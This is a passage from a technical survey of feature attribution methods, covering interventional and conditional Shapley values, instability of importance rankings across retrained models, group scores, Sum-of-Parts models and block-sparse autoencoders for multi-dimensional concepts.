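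On five airport, beach and city scenes, the full method had the highest detection accuracy of the eleven methods compared. Its accuracy, measured as the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, ranged from 0.953 to 0.998. Within the method, the map of $\theta$ located the anomalies better than the map of remainders in every scene, with gains of 0.001 to 0.078, and this comparison isolates the value of the groups. However, Yu and colleagues set one of the limits to 1 for scenes with few anomalous objects and to 50 for scenes with more, and a user would have to guess which value to use.

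The experiments tested detection rather than attribution, since the labels mark objects in the scene and the method doesn't explain any model's prediction. The idea could apply to attribution where variables have natural neighbours, such as pixels or successive hours of sensor readings. It is less useful for variables whose order is arbitrary, such as temperature, humidity and day of the week.

### Corrections and causes

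A correction $\delta$ describes the model's behavior, in that the model would have predicted something close to $y$ if the input had been $x + \delta$. The building's calendar inputs were right on 19 October, so correcting them would have been a mistake. The method selected them because they were the closest available substitute for a variable that the model lacked. A wrongly set clock in the monitoring system or a group of employees staying at home could have produced the same scores. Idé and Abe also point out that no attribution method can give a sensible answer if $y$ is badly wrong, for instance because the meter has failed.

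Corrections that are faithful to the model can hide the cause of an anomaly. Suppose a failing pump reduces the flow of cooling water, and the model uses the flow but not the pump's own readings. The whole correction then goes to the flow. This describes the model correctly, but it leads the engineer to investigate the flow instead of the pump.

Tracing the fault to the pump requires a causal model, as Takeishi and Kawahara acknowledge. In *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, Takada and Shingaki (2026) use a model in which each variable is a function of the variables upstream of it plus its own random disturbance. The model has one version for normal operation and another for the incident. They switch the functions and disturbances from the normal to the incident version one at a time, let each change propagate downstream, and record how much the expected alarm score changes. The Shapley value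 of each function or disturbance is the change in score from switching it, averaged over all switching orders. For linear systems and quadratic alarm scores, they compute these values exactly without listing the orders, in time that grows with the fourth power of the number of variables.

Functions are separated from disturbances because their effects can cancel, and the same problem can arise when variables are scored as a group. Suppose a change in how a valve responds lowers the alarm score by 4, a new disturbance at the same valve raises it by 5, and an unrelated component raises it by 2. If the valve is treated as one unit, it gets a score of 1 and ranks below the unrelated component, although removing the disturbance alone would clear the alarm.

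For the causal reading, Takada and Shingaki require that each mechanism can change without altering the others, that the disturbances are independent, and that every variable means the same thing before and during the incident. The disturbances are not independent if they share an unrecorded cause, such as a public holiday that changes occupancy, lighting and cooling at once.

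## Correlated inputs and scores for groups

Inputs that share a cause tend to move together, as two thermometers in the same room do. For the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, suppose that every perturbation changes both inputs by the same amount $t$. The output then changes by $4t$. The scores $(3, 1)$ predict a change of $3t + t$, the scores $(2, 2)$ predict $2t + 2t$, and the scores $(4, 0)$ predict $4t$, so all three pairs have an infidelity of zero, as does $(10, -6)$. Under these perturbations, zero infidelity requires the two scores to sum to 4 but doesn't determine how that total is divided between the inputs.

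The formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity needs the inverse of $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]$, which here is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top] = \mathbb{E}[t^2]\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has no inverse because it maps the vector $(1, -1)$ to zero. Adding any multiple of $(1, -1)$ to the scores leaves every predicted change unchanged.

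A penalty may still determine a split, but the split then comes from the penalty and not from the model. As with the two sensors that always agreed, the lasso penalty is the same for $(3,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,0)$, and the elastic net penalty is lowest for the even split. The group lasso penalty is also lowest for the even split if both inputs are in one group. None of these penalties singles out $(3,1)$, the model's real weights.

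Real inputs are seldom perfectly correlated. Suppose the two perturbations have equal variances and correlation $\rho$, and the measured changes in output include some random variation, perhaps from other inputs that change at the same time. The variance of the estimated total of the two scores is then proportional to $1/(1+\rho)$, while the variance of their estimated difference is proportional to $1/(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.99$ the difference has 199 times the variance of the total, so an investigator can know the total precisely and still know almost nothing about how it divides between the two inputs.

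Anyone who can run the model could change $x_1$ alone and see the output change by 3 per unit. This test determines how to split the credit, but it uses inputs that may never occur, such as readings from neighbouring thermometers that differ by ten degrees. The two common kinds of Shapley value differ in whether they allow such inputs.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

Both kinds use the same averaging formula, but they define $v(S)$, the prediction given only the variables in $S$, differently:

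$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $\bar S$ contains the variables outside $S$. *Interventional* values (also called marginal) hold the known variables at $x_S$ and draw the rest from their ordinary distribution, regardless of the known variables' values. *Conditional* values draw the rest only from cases where the known variables equal $x_S$.

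For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, let both inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The interventional values are $(3, 1)$ at every $\rho$. To compute the conditional values, note that the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1 = 1$ is $\rho$, so $v(\{1\}) = 3 + \rho$. Likewise, $v(\{2\}) = 1 + 3\rho$. Averaging over the two orders gives $(3 - \rho,\; 1 + \rho)$. These conditional values equal the model's weights when the inputs are independent and approach $(2,2)$ as the correlation approaches 1.

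Conditional values can even give credit to a variable that the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example in which a hidden coin toss $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input $x_1$ copies $Z$, while $x_2$ copies it with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the opposite value. The model is simply $f = x_1$. With $p = 0.9$ and the input $(1, 1)$, the expected predictions are:

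| What is known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional values are 0.3 and 0.2, so $x_2$, which the model ignores, receives 40% of the credit. If $x_2$ had been 0, the model's output would be the same, but the conditional values would be 0.7 for $x_1$ and −0.2 for $x_2$.

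This is consistent with the Shapley axioms. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) lists the four axioms that single out the Shapley value. One of them, the dummy player axiom, gives zero to any player that contributes nothing to $v$. Under the conditional definition, learning $x_2$ changes the expected output, so $x_2$ isn't a dummy player even though $f$ never reads it.

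Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault to credit a variable that the model does not use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over this "indirect influence", in which some consider the credit desirable because the variable carries information about the ones the model uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that uses body mass index but not weight. Conditional values credit weight because they consider only indices that make sense for the known weight. They also require a further model of how the inputs depend on one another. Interventional values require running $f$ on inputs unlike its training data, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that some of these inputs may be physically impossible.

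*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the application. It compares them on credit-risk modelling and biological discovery, and a different one does better in each. Interventional values are true to the model, while conditional values are true to the data. Since faithfulness is about what the model computed, interventional values are the natural choice here. The case for them is stronger when the input is anomalous, because the usual correlations may already have broken down. If one of two thermometers has failed, the model ran on readings that normally never occur together, and a conditional distribution estimated from normal days provides little information about them.

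*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal model of the inputs to divide a variable's total effect on the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other inputs. In the coin example, changing $x_2$ does nothing to $x_1$, because both depend on $Z$, so $x_2$ has no effect of either kind. If $x_1$ had instead been a copy of $x_2$ that was right 90% of the time, $x_2$ would get 0.2 as before, all of it indirect. The joint distribution of the inputs would be the same in both cases, so an investigator cannot determine which analysis applies from data on the inputs alone.

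### No single ranking for all retrained models

So far the model has been fixed, but retraining it can also change the split between correlated inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in the data, $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 3x_2$ predict almost equally well, and which one a training run produces may depend on chance.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem with a computer-checked proof. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of variable $j$ in model $f$, for example its average absolute Shapley value over a dataset. They ask for a ranking with three properties:

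- **Faithful:** it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete:** it places one variable of every pair above the other, without ties. (This has nothing to do with scores that add up to the output.)

The theorem assumes only the *Rashomon property*, meaning that for any two variables $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which $j$ has the higher score and another in which $k$ does. The proof is short. A complete ranking must order the pair, say with $j$ above $k$, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But $k$ has the higher score in at least one model, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

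The proof works for any two variables whose order differs between models. Variables $j$ and $k$ meet this assumption if they play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure involves chance, with no built-in preference between them. Swapping the two inputs of any model that relies more on $j$ gives a model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking, so training produces each order half the time.

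This argument relies on the symmetry of the two variables, not their correlation. Two uncorrelated variables of equal importance can also change places from one training run to the next. Correlation gives the weights more room to differ. In a linear model with error variance $\sigma^2$, one can shift weight from one variable to the other by a distance of up to $\sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon/(1-\rho)}$ before the expected loss rises by $\epsilon$. At $\rho = 0.99$ that distance is ten times as long as for uncorrelated inputs. The shift is along $(1,-1)$, the direction that the perturbations at the start of the section could not resolve.

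### How unequal the scores become

Caraker and colleagues also derived how far one of two equally informative variables can pull ahead of the other in different kinds of model:

| Model | Larger score divided by smaller | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | Later trees see only what the first variable left |
| Lasso | infinite | One variable stays and the others go to zero |
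| Random forest | $1 + O(1/\sqrt{T})$ | The $T$ trees are independent of one another |

Gradient boosting builds small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree splits on $x_1$, it accounts for the signal that $x_1$ and $x_2$ share. The part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ doesn't predict has $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of $x_2$, and in the derivation $x_2$ gets $1-\rho^2$ times as many splits as $x_1$.

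The prediction is much too high for real trees. At $\rho = 0.9$ it is 5.26, while the measured ratios of split counts ranged from 1.30 for trees of depth 3 to 2.49 for trees of depth 10. One reason is that a single split captures at most $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed variable. Multiplying $\rho^2$ by a fitted factor of 0.60 lowers the prediction to 1.95 for trees with one split, close to the measured 1.99. For trees of depth 3, the ratio barely changed with the correlation, staying between 1.19 and 1.32, because each tree can split on several variables.

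The infinite ratio for the lasso depends on an assumption that is too strong, namely that the lasso keeps exactly one variable from any correlated group. If two variables have equal true coefficients and a correlation below 1, the lasso problem has a single solution in the limit of infinite data, and by symmetry that solution gives both variables the same coefficient. The lasso drops one of them only because of noise in a finite sample, and it is more likely to do so as the correlation rises. Caraker and colleagues did not test their lasso and forest results experimentally.

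In a random forest, each variable in a group of $m$ gets about $T/m$ splits, with chance deviations on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. The scores therefore converge as the forest grows, but their ranking remains random because chance decides which of the nearly equal scores is larger. A reader can see from the sizes of the scores, but not from the ranking alone, that the variables are about equally important.

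### How often rankings change

In the Wisconsin breast cancer data, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 boosted models, their importance order changed 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. But correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order only 2% of the time. On real loan data with 32,581 records, three correlated pairs never changed order, because one member of each was clearly more important.

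Some of the instability came from the evaluation. When each of the 50 models had its own split of the data into training and test sets, 162 of the 435 pairs changed order more than 10% of the time. With the split fixed and only the random seed varied, the number fell to 102.

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two. By that standard, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 variables and 93% among those with 20 or more.

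They describe the 68% as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is just above 10%. (They give the chance of detecting such a pair as 32% in one place and 60% in another.) But errors in the other direction are also likely, since a single pair is enough to count a dataset as unstable. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of showing three or more dissenters among 20 models, and with ten such pairs, if independent, it is more likely than not that at least one will. Large datasets have many correlated pairs, which probably explains part of the jump from 35% to 93%. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common in tabular data, but it doesn't show what fraction of published rankings would change.

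The theorem still applies to conditional Shapley values if the two variables have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. It is unclear how different the effects must be for the order to become stable. When the correlation was 0.9 and the effects differed by 0.2, one series of simulations still had 48% reversals, while a finer series had none.

### Averaging over models

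The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train $M$ models with different seeds, average each variable's importance over them, and report a tie where the averages are too close to call. For a pair $j$ and $k$, let $\bar D$ be the average difference between their scores and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference across models. The pair counts as tied if

$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}} < 1.96 .$$

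If the true difference is $\Delta$ and its standard deviation across models is $\sigma$, getting the order right 95% of the time takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models.

On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut reversals within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the data used to compute a single model's Shapley values left the rate at 18.8%, because the disagreement comes from differences between models, not from the calculation. For the breast cancer pair, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time, and about 120 models are needed according to the formula. The rate fell to zero at 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models, enough for only one average of that size.

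A tie under this rule means that $M$ models were too few to separate the two variables, not that they matter equally. A larger $M$ may separate them. The method also multiplies the computation needed for training by $M$, and it can't be used on a model that can't be retrained, such as the commercial prediction tool for the office building.

### One model or many

The theorem describes a conflict between faithfulness to one model and stability, which here means agreement across all the models that training might have produced. (Stability under small changes to the input is a separate property.) Suppose half of all training runs give $3x_1 + x_2$ and the other half give $x_1 + 3x_2$. The average scores, $(2, 2)$, are a fair summary of the training procedure but are wrong for both models. If the first model is in use and the sensor for $x_1$ fails, each unit of error in $x_1$ moves the output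 by 3, not 2.

The scores for an anomalous output should therefore come from the model that produced it. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. For debugging, they advise reporting that model's scores with a warning that they might change after retraining. The warning is useful if someone wants to generalise, for example from "this model relied on income" to "income predicts default".

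They simulated loan decisions by training 25 models on 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2% would get a different main reason depending on which model supplied it. Averaging across the models made the reasons completely stable. But if the lender refused an applicant because of one model's output, that model's reason is the faithful one, and the averaged reason may be a factor that had little to do with the refusal. A lender that wants reasons to be both stable and faithful would also have to use the averaged models to make its decisions.

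Attribution methods can also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The model was the same, so the disagreement came from the methods measuring different things, not from retraining.

### Shapley values for groups

If the data determine only a group's total, one can score the group as a whole. The *group Shapley value* treats each group as a single player whose members all join at once. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) uses the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of single variables, so for a set of groups $T$, $v(T)$ is the prediction given all the variables in those groups. The usual guarantees still hold. For example, a group that never changes the prediction gets a score of zero.

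*groupShapley* (2021) points out that adding up the Shapley values of a group's variables generally gives a different score from treating the group as a single player. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, each variable's Shapley value is $\tfrac13$, so the first two together have $\tfrac23$. If those two form a group and $x_3$ stands alone, there are two players, and each gets $\tfrac12$ because the output is zero unless both are present. Both answers are legitimate, but they depend on whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ count as one contributor or two. Reports of group scores therefore need to list the groups, much as reports of other attributions need to state the baseline.

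Working with groups directly also takes less computation. The office building's model has twelve inputs, which form 4,096 subsets. Combining the seven day-of-week inputs into one leaves six players and 64 subsets. Summing single-variable values afterwards saves no computation, because it requires computing all of them first.

If the groups are independent of one another, using group scores also removes the need to choose between interventional and conditional values. The variables in one group then carry no information about those in other groups, so the two definitions of $v$ agree on every combination of whole groups. For example, let $f = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, where all means are zero and $x_3$ is independent of the other two. The group of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets 4 and $x_3$ gets 2 under either definition, however correlated $x_1$ and $x_2$ are. *Stability theory of game-theoretic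 group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) forms such groups by clustering the variables on a measure of their dependence. Real clusters are rarely fully independent, so the two kinds of score will usually differ a little.

The *Owen value* uses groups to score individual features. *Shapley Sets* (2023) explains that it first divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members, using a Shapley value at both steps. In the product of three variables, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ grouped, $x_1$ and $x_2$ get $\tfrac14$ each and $x_3$ gets $\tfrac12$. Dividing a group's share involves revealing single variables, so the scores again depend on the choice of $v$. For $3x_1 + x_2$ at a correlation near 1, the pair's total of 4 splits into $(3,1)$ with interventional values and nearly $(2,2)$ with conditional ones.

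*Shapley Sets* groups variables that *interact* in the model, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another, whereas earlier methods grouped variables that are correlated in the data. The inputs to $3x_1 + x_2$ do not interact even if they are perfectly correlated, while those to $x_1x_2$ interact even if they are independent. Correlation makes it hard to learn from realistic data how to split credit between variables, and retraining or separate perturbation is relevant to that problem. When variables interact, no split describes the model fully, however much data there is.

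### Limits on single-variable scores

*Sum-of-Parts* is a way of building models whose predictions are sums over groups of inputs. The case that You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, make for it starts from the limits of single-variable scores. Let $\alpha_i$ be the score of variable $i$. The *deletion error* for a set $S$ is the gap between the drop that the scores predict and the drop that occurs when the variables in $S$ go to zero:

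$$\Big|\,f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) - \sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,\Big| .$$

The *insertion error* is the corresponding gap when the variables in $S$ appear in an otherwise blank input. You et al. sum each error over all subsets and look for the scores that minimize the total.

Their deletion example is the product of $d$ variables, all equal to 1. Removing one or more of them takes the output from 1 to 0, so to match every deletion exactly, every nonempty set of scores would have to sum to 1. With two variables, the errors for the three possible deletions are $|1-\alpha_1|$, $|1-\alpha_2|$ and $|1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2|$. These total at least 1 because $(1-\alpha_1) + (1-\alpha_2) - (1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2) = 1$.

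You and colleagues computed lower bounds for up to 20 variables, fitted an exponential curve to them, and put forward the exponential growth as a conjecture. For this product, a short calculation proves it. The total is convex and treats all variables alike, so some best solution gives every variable the same score $a$. The total is then $\sum_k \binom{d}{k}|1-ka|$. For even $d$, $a = 2/d$ minimises this, and the minimum is

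$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1 .$$

For 20 variables that is 184,755, spread over 1,048,575 possible deletions, an average error of about 0.18 on an output of 1.

Insertion is less of an obstacle. For a single product, scores of zero are wrong only when every variable is present. You and colleagues therefore use a sum of two overlapping products, $\prod_{S_1\cup S_2}x_i + \prod_{S_2\cup S_3}x_i$, where the three sets are equally large. Here too they conjecture from a fitted curve that the total error grows exponentially, although the project's blog, DebugML, presents this as a theorem. But the number of subsets also grows exponentially, so a growing total doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are getting worse. With 18 variables, giving every variable a score of zero, which explains nothing, leads to a total error of only 128 over 262,144 insertions, less than 0.0005 on average.

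Group scores remove both errors in these examples. A group counts as inserted only when all its members are present, and as deleted when any of them is missing. For the single product, one group with a score of 1 makes no errors. The sum of two products needs two groups, and You and colleagues proved that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$. However, group scores give less detail. The one group for the single product contains every input, so the explanation is perfectly faithful but shows only that all the inputs mattered together.

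The theorems don't involve the distribution of the data, and the examples are hard because the variables interact, although You et al. describe these results as being about correlated features. For $3x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, scores for individual features make no insertion or deletion errors, however correlated the two variables are.

### How Sum-of-Parts models work

A Sum-of-Parts model wraps an existing network, the *backbone*, in two trained components, and makes a prediction in three steps.

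1. A group generator looks at the whole input and proposes up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the image patches or tokens. Groups may overlap.
2. The backbone, whose weights stay fixed, makes a separate prediction $y_i$ from each group with everything else blanked out.
3. A group selector gives each group a weight $c_i$, with many weights exactly zero, and the output is $\sum_i c_iy_i$.

Training uses only the correct final answers, without any labels for the groups. Because the output is the sum of the terms $c_iy_i$, these terms are the exact contributions of the groups. Other attribution methods are applied to a model after training, and their results can fail to match what the model computes.

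You et al. compared the method with 14 others on photographs, simulated maps of matter in the universe, and questions about short texts. Many of the others were ordinary attribution methods, which the researchers turned into models by giving the backbone only the 20% of the input with the highest scores.

| Task | Backbone alone | Sum-of-Parts | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (error rate) | 0.097 | 0.267 | 0.306 |
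| Matter maps (squared error) | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Text questions (error rate) | 0.318 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

Sum-of-Parts was best on the first two tasks and level with the best competitor on the third. The comparison favours it somewhat, because its groups can together cover the whole input while each converted method had only one group. On the photographs, reducing the number of groups from five to two raised the error by 6 percentage points, and using more than five brought little improvement.

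The drop in accuracy is larger when a Sum-of-Parts model is compared with its backbone, because its error on photographs is nearly three times as high. It is a new model, and its explanations are faithful to its own predictions, not the backbone's. It suits someone who is willing to deploy it, but it can't explain why the original network gave a strange answer, and on many inputs it would have given a different one.

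The exact sum also leaves parts of the computation unexplained, including how the backbone processes each group. The generator and the selector receive more input than any one group contains, so a group's weight may depend on content outside it. In principle, the generator could recognise the object and encode the label in the shapes of the groups, the same leak that affects tests which retrain a network on damaged images. You et al. checked for this by training a network to predict the label from the groups' outlines alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for outlines from one competing method.

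The groups overlapped with hand-drawn object outlines more than other methods' groups did, which is evidence of plausibility. You et al. also used the groups to look for errors caused by relying on the background. Objects made up 64.9% of the groups when the model was right and 57.3% when it was wrong, a modest difference that other methods also showed.

In the cosmology task, the model used the maps to estimate the universe's average density of matter and how unevenly that matter is spread. Empty regions, or voids, received more weight than dense clusters in both estimates, in line with earlier work. DebugML, which describes the 2023 version of the work, reports that clusters received more weight for unevenness than for density, but the 2025 paper reports the reverse, with 34.0% for density and 28.5% for unevenness. This reversal suggests caution in drawing scientific conclusions from learned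 groups, even when the arithmetic that combines them is exact.

### Whether groups hide what matters

A group score can hide the member that someone most needs to know about. In the credit-scoring example, income closely tracked ethnicity. If a lender reports one combined score for both, a regulator cannot tell whether the model used ethnicity or only income. Effects within a group can also cancel, as they did at the valve. If a model adds $3x_1$ for one variable and subtracts $3x_2$ for its near-copy, the pair scores close to zero on ordinary inputs.

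Scores for individual features don't reliably show how credit is split within a group when they are based on realistic inputs, so using them instead of group scores would not solve the problem. A lasso may drop ethnicity altogether, which is worse than a group score because it appears to settle the split.

It is better to report the group's total and then test its members separately. For a model in use, the regulator can change the recorded ethnicity, keep income fixed, and see whether the output changes. The altered applicants may be unusual, which weakens conclusions about the size of the effect on typical applicants. But if a decision changes when only the recorded ethnicity does, the model uses ethnicity. Interventional Shapley values summarise many such tests, and an Owen value based on them can be reported beneath the group's total.

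Caraker and colleagues go further and argue that auditing a single model for reliance on a protected attribute is a coin toss if the attribute's proxy competes with an equally important variable. That is true of predicting which variable will rank higher after the next training run, but an audit of the deployed model can still establish what that model does, and that is the model that affects applicants. They also suggest describing the members of a correlated group as "interchangeable contributors", which fits this case badly because two variables may be interchangeable for predictive accuracy while the law permits the use of only one.

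Discrimination is also possible when the model ignores ethnicity, because it may reach the same decisions through income or postcode. Ethnicity then has an interventional score of zero but a conditional score well above zero. The group's total is useful here because it includes both the attribute and its proxies. Deciding how much of that total amounts to discrimination requires a causal account of how the variables are related and a legal or moral judgement about which causal paths are acceptable.

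## Dictionaries whose units are blocks

Investigators scoring input variables usually know some natural groups beforehand, such as the building model's seven day-of-week inputs. Nobody has a list of groups for the concepts inside a network, so a method has to learn the groups along with the directions. Groups are also necessary here because some concepts don't fit in a single direction.

For example, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the activations of the language model Mistral-7B at the names of months. Along their main axes of variation, the months form a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes the model's probabilities for month names. Representing the ring takes two directions, because a strength along just one would put January and December at opposite ends of a line.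 Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, give the example of a tree, which can vary in size, species and leaf colour and still be a tree.

A dictionary may need more directions to represent a concept than there are quantities that vary within it. For example, one number locates a point on a helix, but the curve winds through three dimensions, so a dictionary needs three directions to reconstruct it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses this example for models that control robots, where one block might represent how far a gripper is open.

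An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) tends to cover such a shape with many latents, each active on a small part of it, which is called *feature splitting*. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to month names. The 12 latents that dominated the representation of the months accounted for only 28% of the activity of those 77. Someone reading an attribution latent by latent would see many small scores and could miss that they all belong to one concept.

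### Why sparse autoencoders split concepts

Suppose a concept fills a circle of radius $t$, and the SAE can use only one latent for it at a time. The reconstruction then lies on the line through that latent's direction. With $N$ lines at equal angles, the worst-placed point is $90°/N$ away from the nearest line, so its error is $t\sin(90°/N)$. Keeping every error below 10% of the radius takes 16 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 158. (These numbers roughly double if strengths can't be negative, as in most SAEs.) Two latents active together could reconstruct every point exactly.

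Dalili and Mahdavi generalised this to a concept that spans $b$ dimensions and an SAE that uses at most $k$ latents for it at once. If $k < b$, the number of latents needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(b-k)/k},$$

where $C$ depends on $b$, $k$ and the range of directions that the concept takes. The proof compares areas on a sphere. Any $k$ latents span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, and the points within $\varepsilon$ of it form a band whose area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{b-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose the latents, and the bands together must cover a patch of fixed area. So $N^k$ must be at least proportional to $(t/\varepsilon)^{b-k}$, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

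For a three-dimensional concept with one active latent, ten times the accuracy requires about a hundred times as many latents. With two active latents, it requires about three times as many, and with three, a basis of three directions represents the concept exactly. The bound therefore applies only when fewer latents can be active for a concept than it has dimensions, and SAEs often allow a hundred or more active latents per token. The bound also assumes that the concept fills a continuous patch of directions within its subspace. A helix doesn't, and neither would twelve exact points on a ring, which twelve latents could cover perfectly.

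A test on artificial activations matches the bound where the budget is clearly too small. Each activation was a sum of four concepts, drawn from 256 concepts with 1 to 16 dimensions. With 64 active latents, an average of 16 per concept present, the SAE spread each 16-dimensional concept over about 32 latents. With 32 active latents, it spread each one over 647 and explained 47% of their variance, down from 93%. Four-dimensional concepts used about eight latents at both budgets, probably because each axis needs one latent for its positive side and one for its negative side.

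Dalili and Mahdavi's other argument concerns the penalty and applies even when the budget is large. With two perpendicular latents, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ on the sum of strengths, and the activation $(3, 3)$, the best strengths are $(2, 2)$, as in the lasso's shrinkage step. Half the squared error is 1 and the penalty is 4, for a loss of 5. If the dictionary also has a latent along the diagonal, it can represent the activation by itself with strength 3.24. This lowers the loss to $0.5 + 3.24 = 3.74$, even though the new latent lies in the plane the first two already span.

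In general, let the new direction be a unit vector with coordinates $c$ in the basis. When the basis latents are all active and their signs match those of $c$, the error left by shrinkage has a projection of $\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$ onto the new direction. Activating a latent lowers the loss when this projection exceeds $\lambda$, and $\lVert c\rVert_1 > 1$ for every direction that isn't one of the basis axes. Adding any other direction within the concept's subspace therefore lowers the average loss. In the plane, the same argument applies between any two neighbouring latents, so the loss keeps falling as more latents are added around the circle.

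The group penalty removes this incentive because the length of a block does not depend on its direction. When the only latents are the original two, grouped as one block, the loss at $(3,3)$ is 3.74. Under the ordinary penalty, the loss is that low only when some latent points exactly at the activation.

This analysis assumes ideal strengths for every activation, whereas an SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder. It also doesn't cover SAEs that keep the $k$ strongest latents instead of penalising strengths. For those, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, offer a less formal argument. Representing a $b$-dimensional concept exactly takes $b$ of the $k$ latents, while representing one small region of it takes only one. When $k$ is small, it is therefore better to cover the concept region by region.

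### From a sum of manifolds to a penalty on blocks

Fel and colleagues start from a model of how activations arise and derive the penalty from it. A *manifold* is a smooth shape such as a ring, a sphere or a helix. They assume that each concept has a manifold, that few concepts are present at once, and that the activation is the sum of one point from each of those manifolds. They also assume that manifold $g$ lies in a subspace of $b$ dimensions. If the columns of $D_g$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, and $z_g$ holds the point's $b$ coordinates, then

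$$a = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \varepsilon,$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts present and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension.

To infer the coordinates from an activation, one needs a prior belief about them. Suppose each block is absent with probability $1-p$, and otherwise its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$. An absent block multiplies the prior probability by $1-p$ and a present one multiplies it by $p/V$. In the negative logarithm, each present block therefore adds $\log\frac{(1-p)V}{p}$ compared with an absent one. The noise adds the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ shows that the most probable coordinates minimise

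$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert a - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\frac{(1-p)V}{p}.$$

This is the count version of the group penalty, which does not depend on where the point lies within an active block. Other priors give related penalties. If the coordinates of an active block follow a normal distribution, the result is the count plus a squared penalty on those coordinates. A prior that decays exponentially with the block's Euclidean norm gives the group lasso.

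The derivation supports the form of the penalty better than it supports any particular value of $\lambda$, because $V$ depends on the units of measurement. With $p = 1\%$ and $R = 10$, $\lambda$ is $10.3\,\sigma^2$ for a two-dimensional block and $12.9\,\sigma^2$ for a three-dimensional one. Measuring the same activations in units ten times as large changes $R$ to 1 and the coefficients of $\sigma^2$ to 5.7 and 6.0.

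The prior also replaces each manifold with a filled ball. A block that holds the ring of months can represent the ring's centre equally well, even though that point corresponds to no month. So block sparsity selects the right subspace but doesn't model the shape inside it.

### Four dictionaries built from blocks

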